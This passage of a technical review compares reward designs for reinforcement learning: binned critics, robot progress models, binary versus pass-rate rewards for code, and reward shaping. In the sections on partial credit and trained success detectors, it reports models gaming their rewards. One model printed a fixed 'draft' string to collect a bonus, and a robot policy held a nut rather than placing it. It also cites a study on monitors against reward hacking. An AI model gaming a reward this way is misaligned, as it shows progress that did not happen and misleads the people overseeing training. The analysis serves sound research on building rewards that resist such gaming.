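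The ranking of the encodings is less convincing. Every label in this experiment is 0 or 1, and with these 101 bins a two-hot target puts 92 percent of its weight on the bin that a one-hot target would use and the other 8 percent on its neighbour. So small a change seems unlikely to improve the policy by 2.7 points. Widening the HL-Gauss curve from 0.75 to 1 bin width lowered the result from 18.7 to 17.0 percent, whereas Imani and colleagues found little difference between widths of 0.5 and 4 bins. The table has only one figure for each critic, so random variation in training may account for much of the spread.

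A more informative test compared the critics' predictions directly with the true chance of success at points in competition solutions, which the researchers estimated by running 256 continuations from each point. The HL-Gauss critic's Brier score, a measure of squared error for probabilities, was 19 percent lower than the squared-error critic's. The difference was largest where the true chance was below one half, with scores of 0.121 for HL-Gauss and 0.296 for squared error. Successes are rare at those points, and an overconfident critic reduces how much the model learns from them.

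*Start Classifying* also treats equal average corrections for successes and failures as a sign of a good critic. That evidence is weaker, because a perfect critic's average corrections would be equal only if half the attempts succeeded.

### Bins in current reward models

Robometer uses two-hot targets over ten bins and reports the average of the predicted distribution as its score. Liang and colleagues chose bins so that the model could represent several plausible progress values at once. Taking the average discards that information, so the bins can improve the score only through their effect on training.

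Event2Reward, the model of Nie and colleagues, predicts a distribution over 101 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a label of 0.63 puts about 20 percent of the weight on 0.63 and 18 percent on each neighbour. The curve narrows towards the ends of the scale, and labels of 0 and 1 put all the weight on a single value. The average of every target therefore equals its label exactly, which avoids the problem with finished tasks. The time labels train the whole distribution. The event labels, which require for example that a dropped cup score lower than the same cup before the drop, train only its average.

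A model with binned outputs can produce more distinct scores than it has bins if it averages over them. Robometer averages over its ten bins, so it can give one frame 0.631 and the next 0.638. The five-level model of Lee and colleagues can output only one of its levels, and the progress model of Wu and colleagues can report progress only in steps of 0.1.

### How fine the scores need to be

Those steps of 0.1 were too coarse when Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, used progress scores to select training data. They collected 4,096 recordings of a simulated robot on long tasks, 2,204 of them successful, with an average length of 390 frames. They divided the recordings into segments of ten actions and kept a segment only if the progress score was higher at its end than at its start. They then trained a policy to imitate the remaining segments.

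Wu and colleagues' model, which has 11 possible scores, showed no change across 76.7 percent of the segments. Rounding alone would produce a similar figure. If a robot progresses steadily from 0 to 1 over 390 frames, ten actions add about 0.026. The score changes only when a segment crosses a boundary between scores, and the share of segments that do so equals the gain divided by the step size.

| Possible scores | Step size | Segments in which a perfect model's score would change |
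|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 101 | 0.01 | 100% |

Even a perfect 11-level model would therefore show no change in 74 percent of segments. This is close to the observed 76.7 percent partly by coincidence, since failed runs make less progress, which raises the share, and a noisy model changes its score too often, which lowers it. The model was clearly noisy, because its score fell in 9.6 percent of segments and rose in only 13.7 percent.

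The next table compares the resulting policies. In ARS, the researchers' own system, a general-purpose vision-language model lists the events in a video, checks them against the images and draws a progress curve in steps of 0.001.

| How segments were chosen | Segments kept | Success rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 44.2% |
| 11-level model | 13.7% | 38.6% |
| Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
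| ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| All segments of successful runs | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Progress computed by the simulator | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Selecting with the 11-level model was worse than not selecting. The small number of levels can't be the whole reason, because models with finer scales can also repeat the same score. R²VLM, a progress model that scores from 0 to 100, often repeated an early estimate and showed no change in 79.5 percent of segments. When Hu and colleagues prompted the vision-language model behind ARS to give all its percentages in a single answer, 95.2 percent of segments showed no change, and the policy trained on the few that remained never succeeded.

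Robometer was instead limited by scoring only eight frames per recording. The researchers drew straight lines between those scores. In an average recording, the scored frames are about 56 frames apart, so a brief slip between two of them doesn't show up in the scores, however finely the model scores each frame.

Exact success labels from the simulator did better than either trained progress model in the table, even though they give every segment of a run the same label. ARS did better than the success labels without using the outcome of any run, and it reached 62.2 percent when it was also given those labels. Graded scores can therefore add something to a success label, but here the scores had to be good.

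Lee and colleagues found that five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale when each score covered a whole episode. The results do not conflict, because the step size has to suit the typical difference between the things being compared. One episode may achieve nothing and the next may finish the task, so steps of a quarter are small enough to tell them apart. A ten-action segment covers only about a fortieth of the task, which is much less than one step.

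Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a real robot learned from a mixture of expert and poor recordings. Policies trained with the five-level model's scores did about as well as those trained with a plain success reward, and policies trained with Robometer's scores did much better. They attribute the gap to the five-level scores giving less detailed guidance and often being too high on poor attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of levels.

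Finer scores are useful only if the model is accurate enough to distinguish them. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even on a continuous scale, the model would then identify the direction of a 0.026 gain correctly only 57 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it would be right 82 percent of the time. A team with a coarse or noisy model can instead compare moments further apart. Over 40 actions, steady progress adds about 0.1, enough to change an 11-level model's score nearly every time, but a segment that long may contain both a good grasp and the drop that follows it.

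## Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards in code generation

When a graded reward trains a poor policy, it is hard to tell whether the problem is partial credit itself or a reward model that assigned it inaccurately. Programming tasks largely avoid this ambiguity because their rewards can be computed without a reward model. Each task comes with unit tests, which run the program on an input and check the output. Two rewards can be computed from the results. The binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the pass rate is the share of tests it passes.

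A count of passed tests is reliable only if the tests are correct. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models on artificial programming problems, reports that 5.27 percent of its tests have a wrong expected answer. If such errors were independent, a correct program would pass all of 20 tests only 34 percent of the time, though its average pass rate would be about 95 percent. The errors probably cluster in a few problems, so 34 percent is too low, but bad tests clearly hurt the binary reward more than the pass rate.

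### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most of these studies train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and each program gets a reward r. Its advantage is

(r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the critic used in PPO, so no second network needs training. A related method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

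Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes every test. Under the binary reward, its advantage is 3.87 and each failing program's is −0.26, whether that program was nearly right or nonsense. If none or all of the programs pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of p, the chance that no program in a group of N passes is (1 − p)ᴺ.

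| Success rate | No success in a group of 8 | No success in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

Pass rates usually differ within a group even when every program fails, so the model can still learn from them. It is harder to tell whether it learns the right thing.

### Changing only the reward

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with each reward and kept the other settings fixed. They used 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems, mostly like those in programming contests and job interviews. Each model trained for 768 updates, with 16 programs per problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the models solved in one attempt and at least once in 16.

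| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main run (the first row), the pass rate had a clear lead early in training, but the binary reward caught up. With 16 attempts, the binary reward finished ahead in all four rows, but only by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the main run, only the binary-reward model solved 15 of the test problems and only the pass-rate model solved another eight, a split that chance could easily produce. The four rows also share their test problems, so they are not independent evidence. The results don't establish that pass rates are worse,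 but they make a large advantage for them unlikely in this setting. They also fit the Robomimic result, where an exact binary reward trained good policies and only the learned one did badly.

The early lead was smaller under RLOO, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and RLOO does not. If the pass rates in a group run only from 0.50 to 0.54, this division makes the advantages as large as in a group that runs from 0 to 1.

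A lack of detail in the rewards can't explain the result. Among groups with at least two different pass rates, 47.2 percent of programs scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5 percent of the groups contained three or more distinct scores.

### More tests passed, but no closer to a solution

Li and colleagues argue that a program can pass more tests than another and still be further from a correct solution. One of their problems asks for the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345, for each number in a grid of whole numbers. One program multiplied the whole grid into one enormous number and then divided by each entry. It passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time, and fixing it would require a different method. Another program was closer to a correct solution but failed more tests because of a logical error.

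Suppose the second program passed 10 percent of the tests, and the group also had two other failures.

| Program | Pass rate | Advantage under pass rate | Advantage under binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow method | 0.84 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Good method with a bug | 0.10 | −1.36 | 0 |
| Another failure | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Another failure | 0.40 | −0.23 | 0 |

Rewarding the pass rate trains the model to use the slow method and avoid the one that needs only a small repair. The binary reward leaves the model unchanged, which is better here.

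To see how common this is, the researchers took 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, compare each failure with a correct solution and classify it as a near miss or a fundamentally different approach. Both types appeared in 318 groups. In 116 of these (36.5 percent), the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. This share stayed between 29 and 37 percent when the researchers changed the instructions or the judge. The best near miss scored at least as well in nearly two thirds of the 318 groups, so the pass rate is noisy but still somewhat useful.

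To measure the effect on training directly, they also updated the model once on the failed programs for each of the 392 problems and checked whether a known correct program had become more likely. With pass rates as the reward, the correct program's probability hardly changed, because some programs in a group raised it and others lowered it. It rose noticeably more when the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group. Testing a single small update could miss benefits that build up over many steps or that lead to a different correct program. Still, the finding would explain why the denser reward did not produce a better model.

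### Giving less weight to easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also find the plain pass rate a poor reward, but they think it can be fixed. They attribute the problem to easy tests vastly outnumbering hard ones, where a test is easy if more than 80 percent of the model's programs pass it. On 53 percent of the problems, over 90 percent of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before any training. The pass rate therefore mostly measures what the model can already do.

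The VeRPO method gives each test a weight of e^(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of programs that pass it, divided by roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. A hundred equally easy tests together then count about as much as one. The VeRPO paper uses the example of a problem with 100 tests that 95 percent of programs pass and 10 tests that 20 percent pass.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
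| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Score weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO score | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Weighting tests by difficulty alone still favours A because there are so many more easy tests. VeRPO favours B, but it is less obvious that B is closer to a correct program, since it fails half the easy tests. The method simply assumes that passing hard tests is the better sign of progress.

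VeRPO adds this score to a binary reward for passing every test. Across six benchmarks, it beat GRPO with the binary reward by an average of 1.26 points when the model had one try per problem. When the model had up to four tries and saw the test results after each, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

Some of that gain comes from changes other than partial credit. VeRPO also gives a smaller reward to a solution that took more tries, and it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The researchers trained versions with different parts removed, all with up to four tries. The last column averages the scores on the five benchmarks they reported for these versions.

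| Reward | Codeforces | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| VeRPO score alone | 37.6 | 53.7 |
| VeRPO's binary reward alone | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| VeRPO's binary reward plus pass rate | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| VeRPO's binary reward plus difficulty weights | 35.1 | 52.0 |
| VeRPO's binary reward plus VeRPO score | 40.4 | 55.0 |

VeRPO's binary reward accounts for about 3 points of its 8.83-point gain on Codeforces. Adding the plain pass rate to the binary reward brings only one more point, while adding the reweighted score instead brings almost six. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so a one-point difference may be noise, but a gain of almost six points is probably too large to be noise.

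The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, but their main model scored 40.4 percent with one attempt, about the same as before. Their reward did not correct for the number of similar tests, and the difficulty weights in *Beyond Binary* didn't help without that correction either.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to agents that repair existing software. It treats tests that reject the same repairs as one group, then gives more weight to the groups that fewer repairs pass. This consistently beat both the binary reward and the plain pass rate, whether the agent had one, two, four or eight attempts. *RefineRL* (2026) instead squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so a program that gets halfway earns 0.25 and passing the last tenth of the tests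 adds 0.19.

### When the model never succeeds

Partial credit should matter most when no attempt earns the binary reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *RL Grokking Recipe* from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed in all 128 attempts.

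Training with the binary reward made no progress. Training with the pass rate raised the pass rate for about 100 steps, after which it levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When the researchers trained with the pass rate first and then switched to the binary reward, the model still solved under 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved nearly all of them.

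Li and colleagues tried the same sequence, with pass rates as the reward for the first 256 of 768 steps. Their models scored 40.6 percent with one attempt and 57.8 percent with 16, practically the same as with the binary reward throughout. The models could already solve many of the problems, so a warm-up had less to add. The warm-up does not work on all hard problems, either. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never solved one. On the first family, practice on similar but easier puzzles also worked, which suggests that the model needs some way to reach its first successes and that partial credit is one of several.

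Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report a training stall outside programming in *SEVA*. Their model checks a claim against a source and writes out its evidence, reasoning and verdict. A binary reward for the verdict brought no progress in 350 steps. A graded reward for five parts of the answer raised the model's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, from 64.9 to 69.0. They attribute the stall to groups of answers with nearly identical rewards. However, about 37 percent of answers earned the binary reward at the start, and if all claims were equally hard, only 2.5 percent of groups of eight would have had identical rewards. The graded reward may have helped more because it carries extra information than because it is denser.

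### Credit for running at all

A very weak model may pass no tests, and then the pass rate is as uninformative as the binary reward. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) therefore gives credit for earlier stages. A program earns 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 is proportional to the share of tests it passes. A program that computes the right answer but doesn't print it therefore scores higher than one with invalid syntax.

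After training with this reward, a small model wrote syntactically valid programs for 60 percent of 20 test problems, up from 45 percent, but passed any tests on only one problem. Two other training runs lowered the share of valid programs to 15 and 25 percent. With only 20 problems and no matching run under a binary reward, the pilot can't show that staged credit helped.

A larger problem is that a program that prints "0" whatever the question would earn 0.6 under these stages. *Agnostics* (2025) reports a similar problem with a much smaller bonus, used in training Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran properly but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model learned to earn the 0.2, often by announcing a "draft" and printing a fixed string, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained without the bonus.

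Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, crashes 40 percent of the time and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16, less than the guaranteed 0.2 for printing "0". If the crash rate stays the same, the honest attempt has a higher average reward only when it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The bonus therefore favors printing "0" while the model is weak, which is also when the model needs the bonus.

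More detailed rewards do not seem to protect against reward hacking in general. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that hacking began slightly later under graded test rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Paying for changes in progress

A program written in one go gets one score at the end, but an agent that works in steps can earn a reward after each step. An obvious choice for this reward is the change in progress, Φ after the step minus Φ before it, where Φ is the progress at a given moment. In the cup attempt, the robot earns 0.2 for each of the first three steps and loses 0.4 when it drops the cup. The total is 0.2, which equals its final progress.

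Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total always depends only on where the attempt starts and ends. A robot can't build up reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping the cup, since each drop subtracts what the lift added. But a reward that adds up to final progress also has the weakness of a progress label. It favours move B, which never lets go of the cup, over move A, which finishes the task half the time.

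Discounting makes this worse because later rewards count for less, so a robot that gains progress early and loses it late still earns a net positive reward. Tan and colleagues warn that rewarding plain differences in progress then encourages a policy to reach a high-progress state and stay there instead of finishing.

Potential-based reward shaping avoids both problems. It rests on a theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, and it has three parts:

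1. Keep the true reward, such as 1 for a finished task.
2. At each step, add γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where γ is the discount factor.
3. Set Φ to 0 at the end of every attempt, however it went.

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The third rule removes the first term and leaves −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy, so the added rewards can't change which policy is best. This holds even if Φ is a bad measure of progress (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no other reward based on single steps gives the same guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

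The table compares the average reward for the two moves, without discounting.

| Reward | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changes in progress only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Success plus changes in progress | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The same, with progress set to 0 at the end | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, B gains 0.8 during the attempt and loses all of it at the end. In the row above, A scores higher than B, but B would score higher if A succeeded less than 40 percent of the time.

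The theorem covers the best policy but not how quickly training finds it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a maze that contains lava. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal during an attempt and 0 once the attempt ends. Any step that ends the attempt, including a step into the lava, then raises Φ and earns a bonus. The paper predicts that this shaping will make a policy that still moves almost at random die more often. Adding a constant to Φ everywhere except at the end changes these early incentives but not the best policy.

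Proper shaping also conflicts with GRPO when GRPO scores whole attempts. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's score. GRPO then removes that constant by subtracting the group average, and a group of failures again provides no training signal. A team that wants partial credit to help with such a group has to credit individual steps or give up the guarantee.

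Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, deliberately give up the guarantee. They train agents on long computer tasks, such as turning six months of messy sales records into a clean database. They generate each task from its finished solution, so a program can score the agent's files exactly after every turn. An attempt earns 0.25 times its final progress, plus 1 if it passes the final check. In one group of eight attempts at such a database, two agents submitted incomplete work, five reached their text limit, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. A binary reward would have given all eight attempts a 0.

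The small multiplier limits the damage from rewarding unfinished work. An attempt that passes earns 1.25, and any other earns at most 0.25. A policy that always stops at 0.8 progress earns 0.2, so it beats an all-or-nothing policy like A only if A succeeds less than 16 percent of the time. If the reward were only the change in progress, that threshold would be 80 percent.

Hu and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one on a 9-billion-parameter model. The average graded score on their main test was 0.25 with the binary reward, the same as before training, and 0.29 with partial credit. The share of tasks that the agent fully solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6 to 11 percent. The published percentages imply a test of 18 tasks, so this is a rise from one task to two. Rewarding the level of progress at every turn, instead of the change in progress, also gave an average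 score of 0.29, but more attempts reached the length limit before the agent submitted anything.

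## How trained progress and success models fail in use

A reward model only estimates how good an attempt was, while a unit test or a file check measures it directly. The model's mistakes become harmful once a policy starts learning from them. Several audits from 2026 describe these mistakes, which differ between success detectors and progress models.

### Rising reward without a single success

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The only reward came from their Qwen3-VL success detector, using an instruction they later rewrote. Over five runs the average reward rose, but the arm never fitted the nut.

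As with the can, the detector often accepted an attempt as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. In one example it also rejected a video in which the nut was on the peg, so a policy could get more reward by holding the nut than by placing it on the peg. Training would have seemed to be going well to anyone who watched only the reward curve. The same mechanism may explain why the outcome model in *ProgRM* accepted more than half of the failed runs of the agent trained with it.

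A success detector tuned to avoid false positives can end up rejecting everything, which gives a policy nothing to learn from. When Gumbsch and colleagues searched for a better instruction for the detector, they scored each candidate by the share of failures it rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes it recognised. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. An instruction that makes the detector reject everything scores 1.00, which is higher than the 0.99 for one that recognises every success and rejects 98 percent of failures. Searches that reached a reject-everything instruction rarely moved away from it, so the team ran ten separate searches with different starting points and different models, and kept the best result.

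### Progress on the wrong object

Progress models can fail differently, by predicting progress in runs that achieve nothing. They learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they can do well in training by basing their predictions on elapsed time or by treating any competent movement as progress.

Hu and colleagues built a test for this when they developed ARS. Each of their 500 simulated videos shows a robot picking up one of two objects and putting it down in the right place. They scored every video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that named the other object, which the gripper never approached. The correct score under the second instruction is 0 throughout the video.

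| Model | Correlation with time, correct instruction | Share of the video in which progress rose, wrong instruction | Gap between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.983 | 76% | 0.37 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 82% | −0.05 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 64% | 0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues' 11-level model | 0.828 | 11% | 0.37 |
| ARS | 0.995 | 8% | 0.90 |

The gap is the average final score under the correct instruction minus the average peak score under the wrong one. It is negative for R²VLM, so that model gave more progress to the wrong object at its peak than to the right object at the end. (SOLE-R1 is a reward model that reasons in writing about a video before scoring it.)

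Robometer's score correlates almost perfectly with time, but it still rose during three quarters of the average video in which the robot picked up the wrong object. Its training included videos with mismatched instructions, but those instructions came from different tasks. It is much easier to notice that a robot is stacking blocks when it was supposed to open a drawer than to notice that it picked up the wrong one of two objects.

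The 11-level model looks good in the third column partly because its coarse scale keeps the score flat most of the time. Its gap is no better than Robometer's.

This kind of mistake can ruin training on a real robot. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a robot arm had to put the fruit in the bowl. The initial policy kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded in 10 percent of trials. The policy was then trained with rewards from *TopReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), which scores a video by the probability a vision-language model assigns to the word "True" when the prompt states that the video completes the task. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and the success rate ended at 5 percent. With rewards from D&A, which gave none for the cone, the success rate reached 100 percent in about 90 minutes. The comparison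 isn't entirely fair to TOPReward, which ran on a small open model while D&A ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

TOPReward reacts to the instruction. When Chen and colleagues replaced the correct instruction with one from another task, the typical probability of "True" fell from about 19 percent to under 1 percent. But in Hu and colleagues' two-object test, its score rose during more than 60 percent of the average wrong-object video. A team that tests its reward model only with instructions from unrelated tasks will probably overestimate how well the model follows instructions.

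### Describing the scene before scoring it

TOPReward and D&A both use vision-language models that nobody has trained on robot progress, so a shortage of failed demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. Memmel and colleagues blame confirmation bias. They argue that once the prompt names a task, the model tends to interpret whatever happens as success at that task. In one test, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for the robot's progress in unfolding it. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

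D&A splits the work into three steps to avoid this:

1. A model lists the objects in the video and the instruction.
2. It then describes each frame with the help of that list, but without seeing the instruction.
3. In a separate context, it reads the instruction and the description, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each frame against that.

The researchers tested the parts of the method by ranking finished attempts from new scenes, using Kendall's τ. Direct prompting scored 0.486, and writing down the finished state first raised this to 0.561. Also hiding the instruction during the description lowered the score to 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered for the task. Adding the list of objects solved that problem, and the full method reached 0.626, so hiding the instruction helped only together with the list. About half of the improvement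 came from stating what success means, which is easy to add to any prompt.

Memmel and colleagues also collected 54 videos of difficult tasks, such as weighing out exactly 16 grams of coffee. Half of the videos show failures. The next table compares two ways of judging the same models on these tasks.

| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of finished attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.96 | 0.44 |
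| Robometer | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| D&A | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Five-level model of Lee and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Direct prompting has the best correlation with time and nearly the worst ranking. A score that only counted frames would correlate perfectly with time, so a high correlation doesn't show that a model measures progress rather than elapsed time.

### Setbacks in runs that end well

Correlation with time is also a flawed measure when a robot makes a mistake and recovers. If the robot drops a bottle, a good progress score should fall, but that fall lowers its correlation with time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the correlation between the score and labels that fall during errors.

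Their benchmark contains 3,156 recordings of a real robot turning parcels over and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Such labels are rare, which makes the benchmark useful, but every recording ends in success, so it can't be used to test for false positives at the end of a failed attempt. The parcel task also provides few errors to test on, with only 461 error frames out of 584,348, or 0.08 percent.

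If a model's score is off by 0.5 on every error frame, this adds only 0.0004 to its average error over all the parcel frames. It adds 0.016 in the bottle task, where 3.1 percent of frames are errors.

The researchers' model, REMORA, predicts a distribution over 201 progress values. When two stages look alike, the distribution can have two peaks, and REMORA picks the one nearest to its previous estimate. The researchers compared this rule with taking the median of the same distribution.

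| Task | Test recordings with an error | Average error, nearest peak | Average error, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.060 |

The choice seems to make no difference on parcels, but on bottles the median nearly doubles the error. The tasks also differ in other ways, so errors may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a team that had tested only on parcels would have had no reason to prefer either rule.

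REMORA's advantage over SARM, the stage-based model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels, was also smaller on bottles. REMORA's average error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035, but SARM ordered the moments slightly better (0.978 against 0.959).

The labels understate some setbacks. Under the labelling rule, progress falls during an error no faster than it was rising just before, and it starts rising again as soon as the marked error ends. If a robot spends ten seconds gaining 0.2 and then drops the bottle in half a second, the label falls by at most 0.01. A model that matches this label gives a policy almost no penalty for the drop. REMORA's rule works well for such small, gradual declines, but it might respond too slowly to a sudden loss of most of the progress, because the nearest peak would often be the old one.

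### Two outputs of one model on the same runs

Robometer outputs both progress and success, so a test can compare the two on the same attempts, with the same network and training data. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Progress Probes P²* while looking for a way to detect failures as they happen.

The researchers recorded π0.5, a robot policy built on a vision-language model, making 600 attempts at six simulated tasks. Half the attempts failed, and the researchers marked by hand when each of these went wrong. Their alarm goes off when the predicted progress falls far enough behind the progress a successful run would normally have made by that time. They applied this procedure to both of Robometer's outputs.

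The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. The first column of results counts each attempt once, using its highest alarm score. The second counts each moment separately and measures how well the alarm scores separate the moments after a failure from all the others.

| Source of the score | Whole attempts | Single moments |
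|---|---|---|
| Robometer, progress output | 0.779 | 0.666 |
| Robometer, success output | 0.514 | 0.316 |
| Robometer after extra training, progress output | 0.922 | 0.830 |
| Robometer after extra training, success output | 0.505 | 0.407 |
| Linear probe on the policy | 0.909 | 0.788 |

The extra training used 300 successful and 300 failed attempts at these tasks. It greatly improved the progress output, but the success output was afterwards no better than guessing on whole attempts.

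Robometer's success labels stay at 0 until the final frame, so the correct output in the middle of a perfect run is the same as in a hopeless one. A low score at that point doesn't indicate a problem. The result of 0.316, well below guessing, may be because the moments after a failure come late in an attempt, when success scores tend to be higher than at the start. Neither the low mid-run scores nor the 0.316 result shows that Robometer can't recognise success.

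The success output does much better at judging finished attempts, which is what it was built for. In TOPReward, Chen and colleagues tested it on 279 finished attempts by a different robot, 129 of them failures, and its AUROC was 0.930. The robots and tasks differ between the two studies, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that this test judged attempts after they had ended. A success model trained on final outcomes is suited to judging completed attempts, and a progress model is suited to monitoring them as they happen.

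Even the progress output is less useful as an alarm than you would expect from the 0.779 figure. When Bhardwaj and colleagues allowed false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts, it caught only 33 percent of the failures by the end, compared with 72 percent after the extra training.

The linear probe in the last row is a simple formula that estimates progress from the policy's internal activations. It was trained only on time labels from successful runs. Such labels made a poor failure detector in the earlier finding, but they probably work here because the alarm compares the probe's estimate with the progress expected by that time. A stuck robot falls behind schedule, so the probe only has to detect that it has stopped advancing. Some of the probe's success may come from the clock alone. Expected progress keeps growing with time, so an attempt that runs longer than average raises the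 alarm even if the probe's estimate indicates that the task is finished.

An alarm of this kind can miss a failed attempt that takes about as long as a successful one. In a second test with 120 attempts on a real arm, the probe's AUROC for single moments averaged 0.72 over six tasks, compared with 0.66 for Robometer's progress output and 0.32 for its success output. But the probe's AUROC was 0.26 on one task, pouring coffee beans without spilling any. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a few spilled beans take up very little of the image and that the arm's movements can look normal. Pouring also takes about as long whether or not the beans land in the bowl.

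### When high progress goes with failure

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures near misses with the high-progress failure rate, which is the share of failures among attempts whose final progress score is above 0.8. If 40 attempts score above 0.8 and 10 of them fail, the rate is 25 percent.

The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that got a high score, while the high-progress failure rate is the share of high-scoring attempts that failed. The second is closer to what affects a policy in training, because the policy learns mainly from attempts that score well.

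The researchers trained small agents on artificial websites whose databases they controlled. For a task such as buying a wireless mouse for under $30, a program checks whether the agent visited the right product, the price fits, the mouse is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order exists. The progress score is the weighted share of these conditions that hold. The researchers compared this score with two others on attempts by partly trained agents. One rewards visible activity, such as clicks and form entries, and the other comes from a language model that judges the rendered pages.

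The score from the database had a much lower high-progress failure rate than either alternative. It was also close to calibrated, so about 70 percent of attempts with a score of 0.7 succeeded. The activity score was far too optimistic, because an agent can click and type a lot without meeting any of the conditions. The language model did better, but it overrated attempts where the page looked right but the database was wrong.

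The database score is computed from the same records that define success, and its scale makes some mistakes impossible. A reward model would have neither advantage. When success means meeting five equally weighted conditions, a failed attempt can't score above 0.8, so it never enters the calculation. The results are therefore better evidence against judging from the screen than for any particular way of training a reward model. A reward model that sees only screenshots has the same problem as the language model.

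A high rate shows only that high progress can't be used as a measure of success for that policy. The progress scores may still be correct, since an attempt can be 90 percent done and still fail.

### Equal average error, unequal damage

On Lee and colleagues' test set, Memmel and colleagues report average errors of 0.70 levels for D&A, 0.75 for Robometer and 0.85 for the smaller five-level model. These averages don't show where on the scale the mistakes fall.

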